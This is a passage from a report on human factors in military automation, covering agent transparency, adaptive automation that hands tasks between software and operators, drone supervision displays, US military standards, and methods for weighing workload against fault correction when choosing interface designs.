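Barnes and colleagues describe a follow-up that separated the two. Showing uncertainty improved people's decisions, most clearly by helping them reject bad advice, but did not significantly raise their trust ratings. The trust result should not worry designers, because learning that advice is uncertain gives people no reason to trust it more.

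In experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, displaying uncertainty had no clear benefit. Participants in those experiments only watched the robot, whereas participants using IMPACT had to choose a plan. Knowing that a prediction is doubtful is more useful to someone who can choose an alternative.

### Why the experiments disagree

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched 1,714 papers and found 17 suitable experiments, nine of them military. In six experiments participants responded to an agent's proposals, in five they supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary, and in six they only monitored it. They found that transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, for people who responded to proposals or supervised,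 but the results were weaker for people who only monitored.

Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness. Transparency improved it in some and had no effect in others, but did not reduce it in any. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments measured awareness. One experiment used both SAGAT and SART, and only SAGAT detected an improvement.

Workload rose in only two experiments, and neither is clear evidence of overload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, as we would expect if there was more to read. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The researchers suspected that participants had counted reading the extra text as physical effort.

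The layout of a display may matter as much as its content, which could help explain Skraaning and Jamieson's mixed results with nuclear operators. When displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled, along with other feedback, operators found the task less complex and responded faster to faults. In the experiment that found no such benefit, information about plant-wide automation appeared on separate displays, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the automation had also changed, so the displays may not be the only cause.

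Transparency had mixed effects on speed. Some people avoided hazards or assessed plans faster, but participants in one experiment took longer to respond to an agent's proposals. A few extra seconds hardly matter when a truck won't leave for half an hour, but they do at a supply depot where an improved display left the operator only 3 seconds to spare. In a US Army convoy experiment, short explanations reduced misuse, but superfluous detail hurt performance.

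The value of an explanation also depends on how reliable the advice is. With Mercado's agent, a participant who took 5 seconds to read each explanation would have spent about 13 seconds reading for every bad recommendation. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, that would rise to 500 seconds, and many operators would stop reading the explanations. They would then be less likely to catch the agent's rare mistakes, even with a good explanation on the screen.

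Students and other non-experts took part in 12 of the 17 experiments, so evidence from professionals is particularly useful. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected awareness and performance but not workload. This makes it more likely that the benefits extend to trained military crews, although a navigator often has minutes to decide and the operator at the depot has 12 seconds.

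### Drawing the limits on the map

An operator can also check a plan without reading an explanation if the display shows the system's limits. Suppose a drone is 12 kilometres from base with enough charge to fly 30 kilometres, and the operator wants to send it to a bridge 8 kilometres farther out. Without such a display, he has to add the 8 kilometres to the bridge and the 20 kilometres home, compare the total with 30, and repeat the calculation whenever the drone moves or the wind changes.

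A designer could instead draw a line on the map around every place the drone can visit and still get home. The bridge is inside the line, so the drone can go. If a headwind drains the battery faster, the line moves inwards, and the operator can see when the bridge falls outside it.

Ecological interface design, developed by Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, tries to show how a system works in a form people can take in at a glance. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a petrochemical display that grouped information by the plant's physical parts, their functions and the operator's tasks. People who used it performed better and diagnosed faults better than those who used the existing display. The paper also describes RAPTOR, an interface for Army commanders that includes details such as ammunition, weapons and vehicle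 speed in the picture of each unit.

The petrochemical result supports the general idea, but equations can't predict an enemy's behavior the way they can a chemical plant's. A designer can calculate how far a drone can fly much more reliably than where it will be safe from an ambush. A sharp line around a "safe" area could make a guess look more certain than it is, so the display should show the boundary as a blurred edge or a range of possible lines.

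The drone's range line lets the operator check whether the plan is possible but does not explain why the software chose the bridge. The check does not depend on that reason, so it also works with software whose reasoning nobody can explain.

### A vibrating vest

Designers can make a screen less crowded by presenting some of its information through another sense. Multiple resource theory predicts that a vibration will interfere less with watching video than an extra visual symbol would.

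*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 postgraduate students and research staff, who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone using screens, a vibrating vest or both. Each participant completed three trials in each of the six conditions.

In every trial, up to three other vehicles or drones approached almost at the same time, at 15 metres per second. The position of a vibration on the participant's back showed a hazard's direction. For the drone, another vibration on the chest or abdomen meant the hazard was coming from above or below. Participants then reported the number, positions and order of the hazards and filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires.

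SART scores were higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on, and workload scores did not differ significantly between the three interfaces. But SART counts lower demand as higher awareness. The table shows the parts of the SART score separately for the drone trials, with totals calculated from the average ratings.

| Interface | Understanding | Attention supply | Attention demand | SART score |
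|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 12.9 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only | 14.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 15.3 | 22.0 | 15.8 | 21.5 |

The vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the screens alone, but 3.3 of those points came from lower demand, because participants had less to watch with the screens off. Across the car and drone trials combined, the vest alone did not significantly improve participants' ratings of understanding, while the vest and screens together did. The results therefore support adding a vest to a screen more strongly than replacing the screen with a vest.

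Even that comparison favoured the vest, because its signals always gave the correct direction, while participants with only screens had to find the hazards themselves. In the drone trials the cameras faced forwards, backwards, up and down, so a drone approaching from the side at the same height may not have appeared on any screen. The vest may have helped because it supplied information the screens lacked, not because it used touch.

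Wang and colleagues analysed only the questionnaires, not participants' reports of the hazards, which could have shown whether the vest improved accuracy. The workload finding is also weak because, by their own calculation, the experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which adding touch signals improved performance, most of all when workload was high. This is encouraging for military use, but their own participants had no other task and could take as long as they liked to respond. Testers would have to find out whether a soldier can still feel and interpret the signals while running in body armour, or a pilot while turning hard.

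### A three-dimensional table for drone fleets

In *FleetScape*, the operator wears a headset that shows a miniature three-dimensional city with the drones flying above it, as if on a table in the room. The designers first tried to put everything on the table, but pilots also wanted a flat map and a list of each drone's status. These now float beside the city, and the operator can move them.

The table shows full details only for the drone the operator has selected and reduces the others to simple markers. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler. The same problem would arise on a fighter pilot's display, since a close view of one drone in trouble can hide problems elsewhere.

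Six experienced pilots used the table to supervise simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers froze each seven-minute mission three times to ask SAGAT questions. The results table gives the averages.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
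| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots kept most of their awareness of the mission as the fleet grew but lost track of individual drones. One pilot said he planned the inspection when he had few drones but concentrated on keeping them all safe when he had a large fleet. Another said he would be comfortable flying five in the real world and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

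Productivity with 15 drones may have been lower partly because some drones ran out of nearby points to inspect, and not only because of the pilots' limits. The buildings had 532 inspection points, and 15 drones covered about 480 of them.

The study measured how awareness changed with fleet size, but it had no comparison group using an ordinary flat display, so it does not show whether the table improved awareness. Its averages are also imprecise because only six pilots took part. The researchers caution that they assumed careful planning and routine inspection, and did not test military missions. In their simulation, the buildings always matched the map and no one tried to shoot down the drones or jam their links. A commander could still use such a table to plan a mission, when there is time to walk around it and a delay does little harm.

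### Always, on request or when something changes

An explanation can stay on the screen, appear when the operator asks for it, or appear when a particular event triggers it. Mercado's participants saw the explanation with every proposal, so the results don't show whether they would have asked for it. The choice among these three options depends mainly on whether the operator can tell that he needs the information.

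| When to show it | What to show | Example for the ammunition truck |
|---|---|---|
| Always | What the system is doing, what it will do next, how old its information is and how close it is to its limits | "Waiting for approval. Road last checked at 11:00" |
| On request | Detailed reasons for advice that the operator has time to check | A full comparison of the two roads |
| When triggered | Conflicting information, a changed plan or an action that nobody can undo | "Patrol reports roadblock on chosen route" |

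The display should always show how old its information is, because an operator who believes the picture is current has no reason to ask. The comparison of the roads can stay hidden until the operator doubts the recommendation and asks for it, since keeping it open would cover part of the map.

Showing explanations only for proposals that meet a trigger can save a lot of reading. If software makes 100 proposals an hour and each explanation takes 5 seconds to read, reading them all takes more than eight minutes of every hour. If only ten proposals meet the trigger, reading their explanations takes 50 seconds.

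Triggering a warning based only on the software's confidence is dangerous. At the depot, the software could wrongly label the returning drone hostile with high confidence, and no warning would appear. A better trigger would compare the label with separate facts, such as whether the drone is on its planned route home. Since an interceptor launch is irreversible, the display should also show the main evidence for every launch, even when the software's confidence is high and all the facts agree.

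That evidence has to be short enough to read during the countdown, such as "No beacon, on planned route home".

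## Automation that adjusts to the operator's workload

Even a one-line explanation is too long for an operator who has no attention to spare; he needs less to do, though perhaps only for the next two minutes. Adaptive automation takes over some of his tasks when his workload is too high and returns them when it is too low. Fixed automation always does the same share of the job, so it can leave him bored in quiet periods and overloaded in busy ones.

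### From heartbeat to handoff

Suppose an operator is directing four drones and answering routine messages from headquarters. Adaptive software estimates his workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and tries to keep it between 30 and 70. It works in four steps:

1. Sensors track his heart rate, pupils and gaze, while the software logs how quickly he responds and how many drones need him.
2. A model combines these signals into a single estimate, which is now 76.
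3. The software compares 76 with the upper threshold of 70.
4. Because the estimate is too high, the software takes over the messages or suggests that he hand them over. If the estimate later falls below 30, it returns them.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory published an experiment on this kind of system in November 2025. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues point out that even reliable signals leave open questions such as which task to automate and for how long. A workload estimate of 76 doesn't show whether automating the messages or one of the drones would help the operator more.

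One way to choose is to simulate the operator's thinking and predict the effect of each change. *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* applies this idea to software that moves tasks between members of a team. The model is meant to predict, for example, whether a person who is performing badly would improve with one fewer task.

The software also has to determine why performance has dropped, because slow replies can come from boredom, as in Hart's experiment, as well as from overload. Counting the drones that need help at that moment would make the two causes easier to distinguish.

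### Noisy signals and different people

Suppose the operator is overloaded for 12 minutes of a four-hour mission. The model detects 90% of those minutes, but it also flags 10% of the other 228 minutes as overload. It would flag about 11 minutes correctly and 23 incorrectly, so if each flagged minute triggered a takeover, about two-thirds of the takeovers would be unnecessary.

Averaging the signal over a longer period removes some of the noise but delays the response. If the software averages the last 60 seconds and the operator's workload jumps from 50 to 90, the average takes 30 seconds to reach the threshold of 70. The operator at the supply depot had only 12 seconds to stop a mistaken launch. This kind of adaptive automation therefore suits workload that builds over minutes better than it suits sudden emergencies.

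A model that works for one person may also fail for another. Suppose the software treats a heart rate above 90 as overload. One operator has a resting rate of 55 and reaches 85 under severe pressure, so he never gets help. Another has a resting rate of 80 and reaches 92 when she is only slightly busy, so the software keeps taking her tasks away.

Measuring the change from each person's resting rate would solve this problem, but the resting rate also varies. Vogl and colleagues asked their participants to avoid caffeine for 16 hours, alcohol for 24 and nicotine for two. Armed forces can't expect that of every crew before every mission, so the software would have to handle signals that change for reasons unrelated to the job.

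### Switching back and forth

Even with a perfect workload estimate, the software can keep taking and returning tasks if the thresholds are too close together. Suppose it takes over the operator's messages when his workload rises above 70 and returns them when it falls below 50, and that taking them over lowers his workload by 25 points. At 72 the software takes the messages and his workload falls to 47. The software then returns them, his workload rises to 72 again, and the cycle repeats.

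With a lower threshold of 30, his workload would settle at 47 and the messages would stay with the software. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be larger than the biggest change in workload that a handoff causes, with some allowance for noise. The designer could also set a minimum time between switches. However, a wide gap can leave an operator at 69 for an hour without help, and a minimum time means a mistaken takeover takes longer to correct.

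Switching a task between manual and automatic control can also add to the operator's workload. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) compared computer models of workload with ratings and objective measures from three experiments, each with 40 people doing several tasks at once in a simulation. The results indicate that workload stays raised for a time after a switch, possibly because people check whether the automation is doing the task properly or have to work out where it left off.

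This affects how long the automation should keep a task. Suppose a takeover reduces the operator's workload by 15 points, but every switch adds 10 points for the next 60 seconds. His workload then falls by only 5 points in the first minute. Switching the task to the automation and back adds 10 points for 120 seconds in all, so a takeover shorter than 80 seconds increases his workload overall.

Software designed without allowing for this effect may also treat workload that is still high 20 seconds after a takeover as a sign that one task was not enough, and take over a second, which adds another switch. Rowan concluded that workload models and system designs need to allow for the extra load.

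### Twenty-four aviators and four tasks

In the Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues avoided the problem of noisy signals so that they could study the handoffs themselves. They tested 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, in a simple desktop simulation with four tasks running at once. The aviators pressed a button when one of four lights came on, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level.

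Automation could do any of these tasks, but the researchers set it to score about 80% on three of them and 85% on the joystick task, which is similar to or slightly better than a beginner's score. An aviator who handed over every task would therefore not get the best result.

Vogl and colleagues estimated workload from a task model instead of physiological signals. They used IMPRINT, the Army's workload prediction tool, to calculate a score for each of the 192 possible combinations of task demands. During the simulation, the software looked up the score for the current combination. It could also predict workload five seconds ahead because the researchers had scripted the events in advance.

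This method gives a steady estimate, but it measures the demands of the job, not the state of the person. A tired aviator and a rested one would get the same score at the same point in a mission. A real mission also has no list of coming events. The researchers recorded heart rhythm and pupil size only to measure the effects of the automation, so the experiment tests how to hand over a task but not whether sensors can detect when to do it.

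Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff:

- The transparent display had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds, and the opaque display had only the automation switches.
- In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

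The table shows average results. Vogl and colleagues published the performance scores as negative numbers so that a higher number always meant more workload. The table leaves out the minus signs, so higher performance scores are better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
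| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring the lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Communications | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| SAGAT perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

### What changed when aviators had a choice

Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension scores by an average of 0.20 over forced handoffs (F(1,23) = 38.09, p < .001), a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

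One comprehension question, which asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, helps explain the result. An aviator who has just flipped a switch is more likely to remember it than one whose software flipped it, as the generation effect would predict. The result is therefore good evidence that consent helps people keep track of the automation's mode, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand the rest of the flight.

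Aviators also scored much higher on communications when handoffs were voluntary, at about 69 compared with 44. Vogl and colleagues treat this score as a measure of workload, but it may be the experiment's most important result for a commander, because a crew that misses radio instructions can endanger a mission regardless of how busy it feels.

However, perception scores were lower with voluntary handoffs (p = .020). Thinking about the suggestions may have distracted operators from the lights and gauges, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

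The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. When automation was managing the fuel, aviators spent about 13% of their viewing time on that task with voluntary handoffs and 18% to 33% with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less viewing time as a sign of greater trust, but the automation was only about 80% reliable, so it could also reflect complacency. Scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two kinds of handoff.

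The "forced" automation took tasks without asking and prevented aviators from taking them back. The experiment did not test these two restrictions separately, so it cannot show which one caused the harm. A system that takes over at once but lets the operator cancel might preserve more comprehension and control.

### Did the transparent display raise workload?

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, and they advise designers to use opaque displays during demanding phases of flight. However, the aviators reported no increase. Their NASA-TLX ratings averaged 61.4 with the opaque display and 61.0 with the transparent one (p = .765). The ratings they gave every 30 seconds, their heart rhythm and their pupil size did not differ significantly either.

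The claim rests on an analysis that combined ten measures and found a difference between the displays (p = .002). That kind of analysis can show that two conditions differ without showing which was harder. When the researchers tested each measure separately, only multitasking efficiency and light monitoring differed significantly. Both measure performance, which can change while workload stays the same.

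Both differences are also in the opposite direction from the claim. In the published averages, aviators multitasked more efficiently with the transparent display (0.80 compared with 0.63) and did slightly better at monitoring the lights (67.5 compared with 65.2). *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024), which describes the simulator, explains that a higher monitoring score means a faster response. If the whole difference in monitoring scores came from speed, it would amount to about a tenth of a second.

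The researchers probably misread their own reversed scores. Mislabelled columns could not explain the whole problem, because swapping the two displays' labels would make the multitasking result match the text but would also reverse the finding that the opaque display improved comprehension.

That finding matches the averages (p = .006), though most of the benefit came with forced handoffs. With voluntary handoffs, comprehension was almost the same on both displays.

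The report also says that the opaque display improved projection, but the average score was lower with the opaque display (0.29) than with the transparent one (0.63), and the report's own conclusion credits transparency with "supporting projection". The projection scores are doubtful evidence in any case. One question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with anticipating danger. In the opaque, forced condition, the scores were spread almost as widely as the scale allows (a standard deviation of 0.41), as if about five aviators had got full marks and the other 19 nothing. The other conditions show no such pattern, so the questions or the scoring may have differed between sessions.

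The report's analyses also conflict on handoffs. In the direct comparison, comprehension was better with voluntary handoffs. The researchers used another analysis to find the combinations of measures that best distinguished the four conditions, and interpreted the result as linking forced handoffs to richer comprehension. They acknowledge that the two analyses can rank the conditions differently. Average comprehension was higher in both voluntary conditions than in either forced one, which supports the direct comparison.

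Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Their data support voluntary handoffs much better than opaque displays. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust, to some extent, how the automation made its decisions, so any effect of the panel could come from the added control rather than the added information. The panel showed an estimate of the aviator's own workload, which is a different kind of transparency from explaining a recommendation, such as why a truck should take the north road.

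The researchers list several limitations of their study. The sample was small and had few mid-career aviators. Each design feature was either fully present or absent, whereas real systems provide such features to varying degrees. Trust may take longer to develop than the sessions allowed. The simulation lacked the complexity, stress and consequences of a real mission, and the laboratory lacked the motion that disturbs sensors in an aircraft.

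The experiment also cannot show that adaptive automation works better than fixed automation or no automation, because all four conditions used it.

### Asking first or taking over

A voluntary handoff leaves the operator in control but gives him another decision to make. If the software makes 12 suggestions in ten minutes and he needs 4 seconds to consider each one, he spends 48 seconds, or 8% of his time, considering them. Because high workload triggers the suggestions, many of them arrive when he is busiest.

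In the Army experiment, the kind of handoff had no significant overall effect on workload (p = .205), so this burden was either too small to detect or offset by the benefits. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) gives some reassurance that busy people will respond to prompts. In that study, 17 Army aviators performed the same four kinds of task and could turn on the automation themselves or respond to a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher.

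Aviators used automation for more total time when they turned it on without a prompt than when they were prompted. Across 68 five-minute trials, they handed over the fuel task without a prompt in 59 trials and the joystick task in 51, but communications in only 25 and the lights in 24. A system that chose tasks only by their predicted effect on workload could easily take over one that the aviator would rather keep.

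Neither the aviators' reported trust in technology generally nor their reported trust in the automation after each trial predicted how much they used it. They used it about as often when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, which suggests that they had not adjusted their behaviour to its mistakes. Designers of adaptive systems may therefore be too optimistic if they assume that people will turn down bad help.

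Ranes and colleagues found that using automation for 10% more of the time was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with lower workload ratings (p = .957). The workload result is discouraging but inconclusive. The aviators accepted more help when they were busy, so periods with a lot of automation would tend to have high workload ratings even if the automation was helping. An experiment that turned the automation on at random would separate its effect on workload from the aviators' tendency to accept help when busy.

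A system that needs the operator's consent does not work when the operator cannot respond. If a pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, a system that only makes suggestions will keep waiting for an answer until the aircraft crashes. Vogl and colleagues cite Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler's argument that forced handoffs can be a vital safety net in such cases. They would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies and have the system state its reason clearly and let the crew take back control quickly.

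A designer could combine the two methods by having the software ask first and take over if the operator doesn't answer. But an operator who doesn't answer may be unconscious, busy or still thinking. The right response depends on the harm a wrong guess would do.

| Situation | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| A busy operator is falling behind on routine messages | Suggest a takeover, act after 10 seconds of silence, and let him reverse it |
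| An aircraft is about to hit the ground | Take over at once and explain afterwards |
| An idle operator could take a task back | Keep the task until he confirms that he has it |
| A weapon is waiting for approval to fire | Never treat silence as approval |

Returning a task to the operator needs particular care, because an estimate of very low workload may mean that he is relaxed or that he has fallen asleep, as one of Hart's participants did. If the software forces a drone back on him while he is asleep, nobody will be directing it. The software should also tell him what has happened to the drone since he last directed it, because he may have been paying attention to something else.

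### Displays that adapt

Software can also change what the operator sees without reassigning tasks. *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) proposes an interface for directing swarms of 30 or more vehicles. It would adapt to the operator's workload, situation awareness and trust, in that order. Workload comes first because an overloaded operator can't absorb the extra information that would improve the other two.

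To reduce workload, the interface could postpone less important tasks or group similar ones so that the operator switches between tasks less often. If that is not enough, it could narrow the options to a single recommendation, or carry out the recommendation and tell the operator afterwards. Kohn and colleagues favour the changes that help most while disrupting the operator's work least.

They also separate the workload caused by the swarm from the workload caused by everything else. Suppose two operators have a workload of 80, one because he is directing vehicles and the other because he is on the radio. Directing the vehicles helps the first operator understand what the vehicles are doing, so taking that work away may reduce his awareness. The second could lose track of the swarm unless the interface postpones what can wait and shows him the most important change when he returns.

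Recognising which kind of help the operator needs is difficult. The proposal distinguishes three states of workload, four levels of awareness and three states of trust, which makes 36 combinations. Software that cannot reliably estimate workload alone would be wrong about the combination more often, and might add explanations for an operator who is already overloaded.

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, is developing a simpler kind of adaptive display called FARSIGHT. The company says FARSIGHT will adjust the timing and content of information according to how urgent it is and how much the operator can take in at that moment. The project builds on the company's work using eye trackers and heart rate monitors to estimate a pilot's workload, fatigue and awareness.

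The company has tested the interface in virtual reality and a desktop simulation, but its account includes no results from either. Its statement that FARSIGHT can enable one pilot to supervise more drones is therefore only an aim.

Holding back messages could reduce the number of drones a pilot can direct. In the earlier convoy example, an operator who noticed problems 15 seconds late had a fan-out of 60/30 + 1, or 3. If the interface delays each drone's request for help by an average of 10 seconds, the fan-out falls to 60/40 + 1, or 2.5. FARSIGHT would have to save the pilot enough time elsewhere to make up for that delay.

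The interface also needs a limit on how long it can hold back a message, whatever the sensors show. If a drone needs an order within 90 seconds and the pilot takes 20 seconds to give one, the message can wait no more than 70 seconds. A small, always-visible counter of waiting messages would at least let the pilot know that the screen isn't showing everything.

A convincing test would pair each pilot using FARSIGHT with a second pilot who flies the same mission and receives messages with the same delays, regardless of his own workload. If the second pilots do just as well, the benefit comes from spacing out the messages, which the Air Force could do without a heart monitor.

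## Setting requirements and choosing between designs

Even if a supplier shows that its display lowers workload, the buyer has to decide how much workload is acceptable and how much awareness or control to give up to reduce it. US standards leave most of these figures for each programme's managers to set.

### What the standards and acquisition rules require

MIL-STD-1472 is the main US standard for designing military equipment around its users. Under revision F, the workload and mental processing that a design demands "shall not exceed operator capabilities" (*MIL STD- Human Engineering*, Department of Defense, 1999). The rule gives no figure for those capabilities, so a supplier and a tester could both accept it and still disagree about whether an interface complies.

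Revision G of *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, from 2012, requires that users be able to find out the system's operating mode at all times, either automatically or on request. A display that kept a drone's mode behind a menu would comply, although an operator should always be able to see the mode. The revision does set numerical limits on how long a computer may take to respond to an input, which an engineer can time.

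As of July 2026, the current version of *MIL-STD-1472* is Revision H (2020). Buyers should take the wording of their requirements from it, since contracts and textbooks may still quote older revisions.

A related standard, *MIL-STD-46855A*, covers the analysis that suppliers do during development. It requires designs to give enough decision support to minimise decisions made under uncertainty, time stress or workload stress. Suppliers must also analyse overlapping tasks, the likelihood and severity of human error, and the potential for recovery. Of these, error recovery is closest to situational control. These provisions set no pass mark for the results of the analysis.

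DoD Instruction 5000.95 covers human systems integration, the Pentagon's term for fitting a system to the people who will use and maintain it. *Human Systems Integration*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), describes this as a management process with seven areas, including training, safety and human factors engineering. Programmes must start planning for it early and weigh the areas against each other. The instruction governs the process, while each programme sets its own workload limits. Britain's counterpart, Defence Standard 00-251, also covers how to manage human factors work during a project.

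The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition school, lists no revision of Instruction 5000.95 between November 2024 and April 2026. But the Pentagon did change related rules in 2026. In January it replaced JCIDS, its process for approving what new systems must be able to do, and in April it amended the instruction on how programmes buy them.

The Pentagon has also adopted a numerical scale of human readiness levels, as the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced. Congress had told it to review the scale and report the level of every major programme, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). A level shows how far a programme has got in preparing a system for its users, but not how many faults those users can correct in time.

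### A workload limit for the Apache

When the Army upgraded the Apache attack helicopter so that its crews could control a drone, it set a limit on crew workload. The upgrade's requirements document put the limit at 6.0 on the Bedford scale, with a goal of 5.0. Pilots use this scale to rate their workload from 1 to 10, based on how much spare capacity they had. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the workload was tolerable but higher than it should be, and ratings of 7 or more mean that it was not tolerable.

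In *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, Durbin and Hicks (2009) tested a prototype of the interface against those limits. Ten Apache pilots trained for two days and then flew simulated escort missions in two-person crews. After each mission they rated their workload on the Bedford scale and their situation awareness on SART. The copilot-gunners wore eye trackers, and experts who watched the missions also rated workload, situation awareness and mission success.

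The pilots' workload ratings were below both limits. They reported that using the drone increased their overall workload, but that its sensor made targets easier to find and both easier and quicker to engage. A buyer who looked only at the overall rating would have missed that benefit.

This is good evidence that trained pilots could do the job under the conditions tested, and the experts' ratings provided a check on the pilots' own. But the test used a simulator built to match the unfinished design as closely as possible, so it could not show how crews would cope with real vibration, danger or lost links. The pilots had also practised the same types of mission during training. The listed measures cover workload, awareness and crew coordination but not whether crews could correct a drone's mistakes in time, so the test provides little evidence about situational control.

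The requirement does not specify whether the limit applies to an average or to the hardest task. Suppose a copilot-gunner rates nine tasks at 4 and dealing with a lost drone at 9. His average is 4.5, which meets the stricter limit even though he found the workload of one task intolerable. A better requirement would limit the rating for each critical task.

### Three designs for the depot

Suppose a buyer is choosing between three interfaces for the air-defence system at the supply depot. Testers have measured workload with NASA-TLX, awareness with SAGAT, and situational control as the share of wrong labels that operators correct before launch. The figures are invented.

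| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 35 | 50 | 68 |
| Workload score (100 minus NASA-TLX) | 65 | 50 | 32 |
| SAGAT questions answered correctly | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| Faults corrected in time | 55% | 85% | 80% |

Design A is pleasant to use, but its operators miss almost half the faults. Operators using Design C know the most and work the hardest. Design B has the best fault correction and comes second on the other two measures.

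The buyer can choose by weighted total, multiplying each score by a weight that reflects its importance and adding the results. With equal weights, A gets (65 + 60 + 55)/3, or 60, B gets 71 and C gets about 65, so B ranks first.

Now suppose the buyer has heard many complaints about overloaded crews and gives workload a weight of 0.7 and the other two criteria 0.15 each.

- A: 0.7 × 65 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.15 × 55 = 62.75
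- B: 0.7 × 50 + 0.15 × 78 + 0.15 × 85 = 59.45
- C: 0.7 × 32 + 0.15 × 82 + 0.15 × 80 = 46.7

Design A now scores higher than design B, although the operators' performance has not changed. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher whenever workload has more than about 62% of the weight.

Alternatively, the buyer can set minimum standards. Suppose it requires operators to correct at least 80% of faults and accepts a NASA-TLX score of no more than 60. Design A fails on fault correction and design C fails on workload, which leaves only design B.

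### The case for each method

A weighted total uses all the results. Under the minimum standards, a design with 79% fault correction and a workload of 20 fails, while one with 80% and a workload of 60 passes. Most commanders would prefer the first design, and a weighted total would let its much lower workload make up for the one-point shortfall in fault correction. A weighted total also ranks every design, whereas minimum standards may leave a buyer with several designs that pass, or none.

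A weighted total lets a gain on one measure offset any loss on another, even though no reduction in workload makes up for the system shooting down a friendly aircraft. With a weight of 0.7 on workload and 0.15 on fault correction, lowering workload by 15 points is worth as much as correcting another 70% of the faults. Few buyers would agree to that exchange if asked directly, but they accept it when they approve the weights.

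Critics of minimum standards object that the limits are arbitrary. Nothing changes in the world at 80%, so why not 75% or 85%?

A buyer can justify a limit by deriving it from the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the depot's software is likely to mislabel five friendly drones a year, and the commander can accept losing one. Operators then have to correct four out of five errors, or 80%. Someone can dispute the forecast or the acceptable loss, but both figures refer to something outside the test. It's much harder to identify facts that would justify giving workload a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.6.

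The buyer can also check whether the exact limits matter. B remains the only design that passes when the fault-correction floor is anywhere above 55% and up to 85%, and the workload ceiling is anywhere from 50 to just below 68, so choosing a floor of 75% or 85% makes no difference here. If a small change in a limit did change the winner, the designs would be too close for that limit to decide between them.

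The maximum for workload is harder to defend than the minimum for fault correction, because NASA-TLX has no universal threshold for excessive workload and the buyer would have to find one for this mission. A limit is easier to set with the Bedford scale, because its ratings already refer to spare capacity and to whether the workload was tolerable.

The better method for a weapon is to set minimum standards for failures that no other strength can make up for, then choose among the designs that pass by weighted total or price. For an unarmed drone that photographs roads, where most mistakes just mean flying again, a weighted total alone may be enough. If no design passes, lowering the standards would defeat their purpose, but the buyer can pay for a redesign or restrict the system's use, for example by keeping it switched off when friendly drones are due back.

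### Scoring an interface with a checklist

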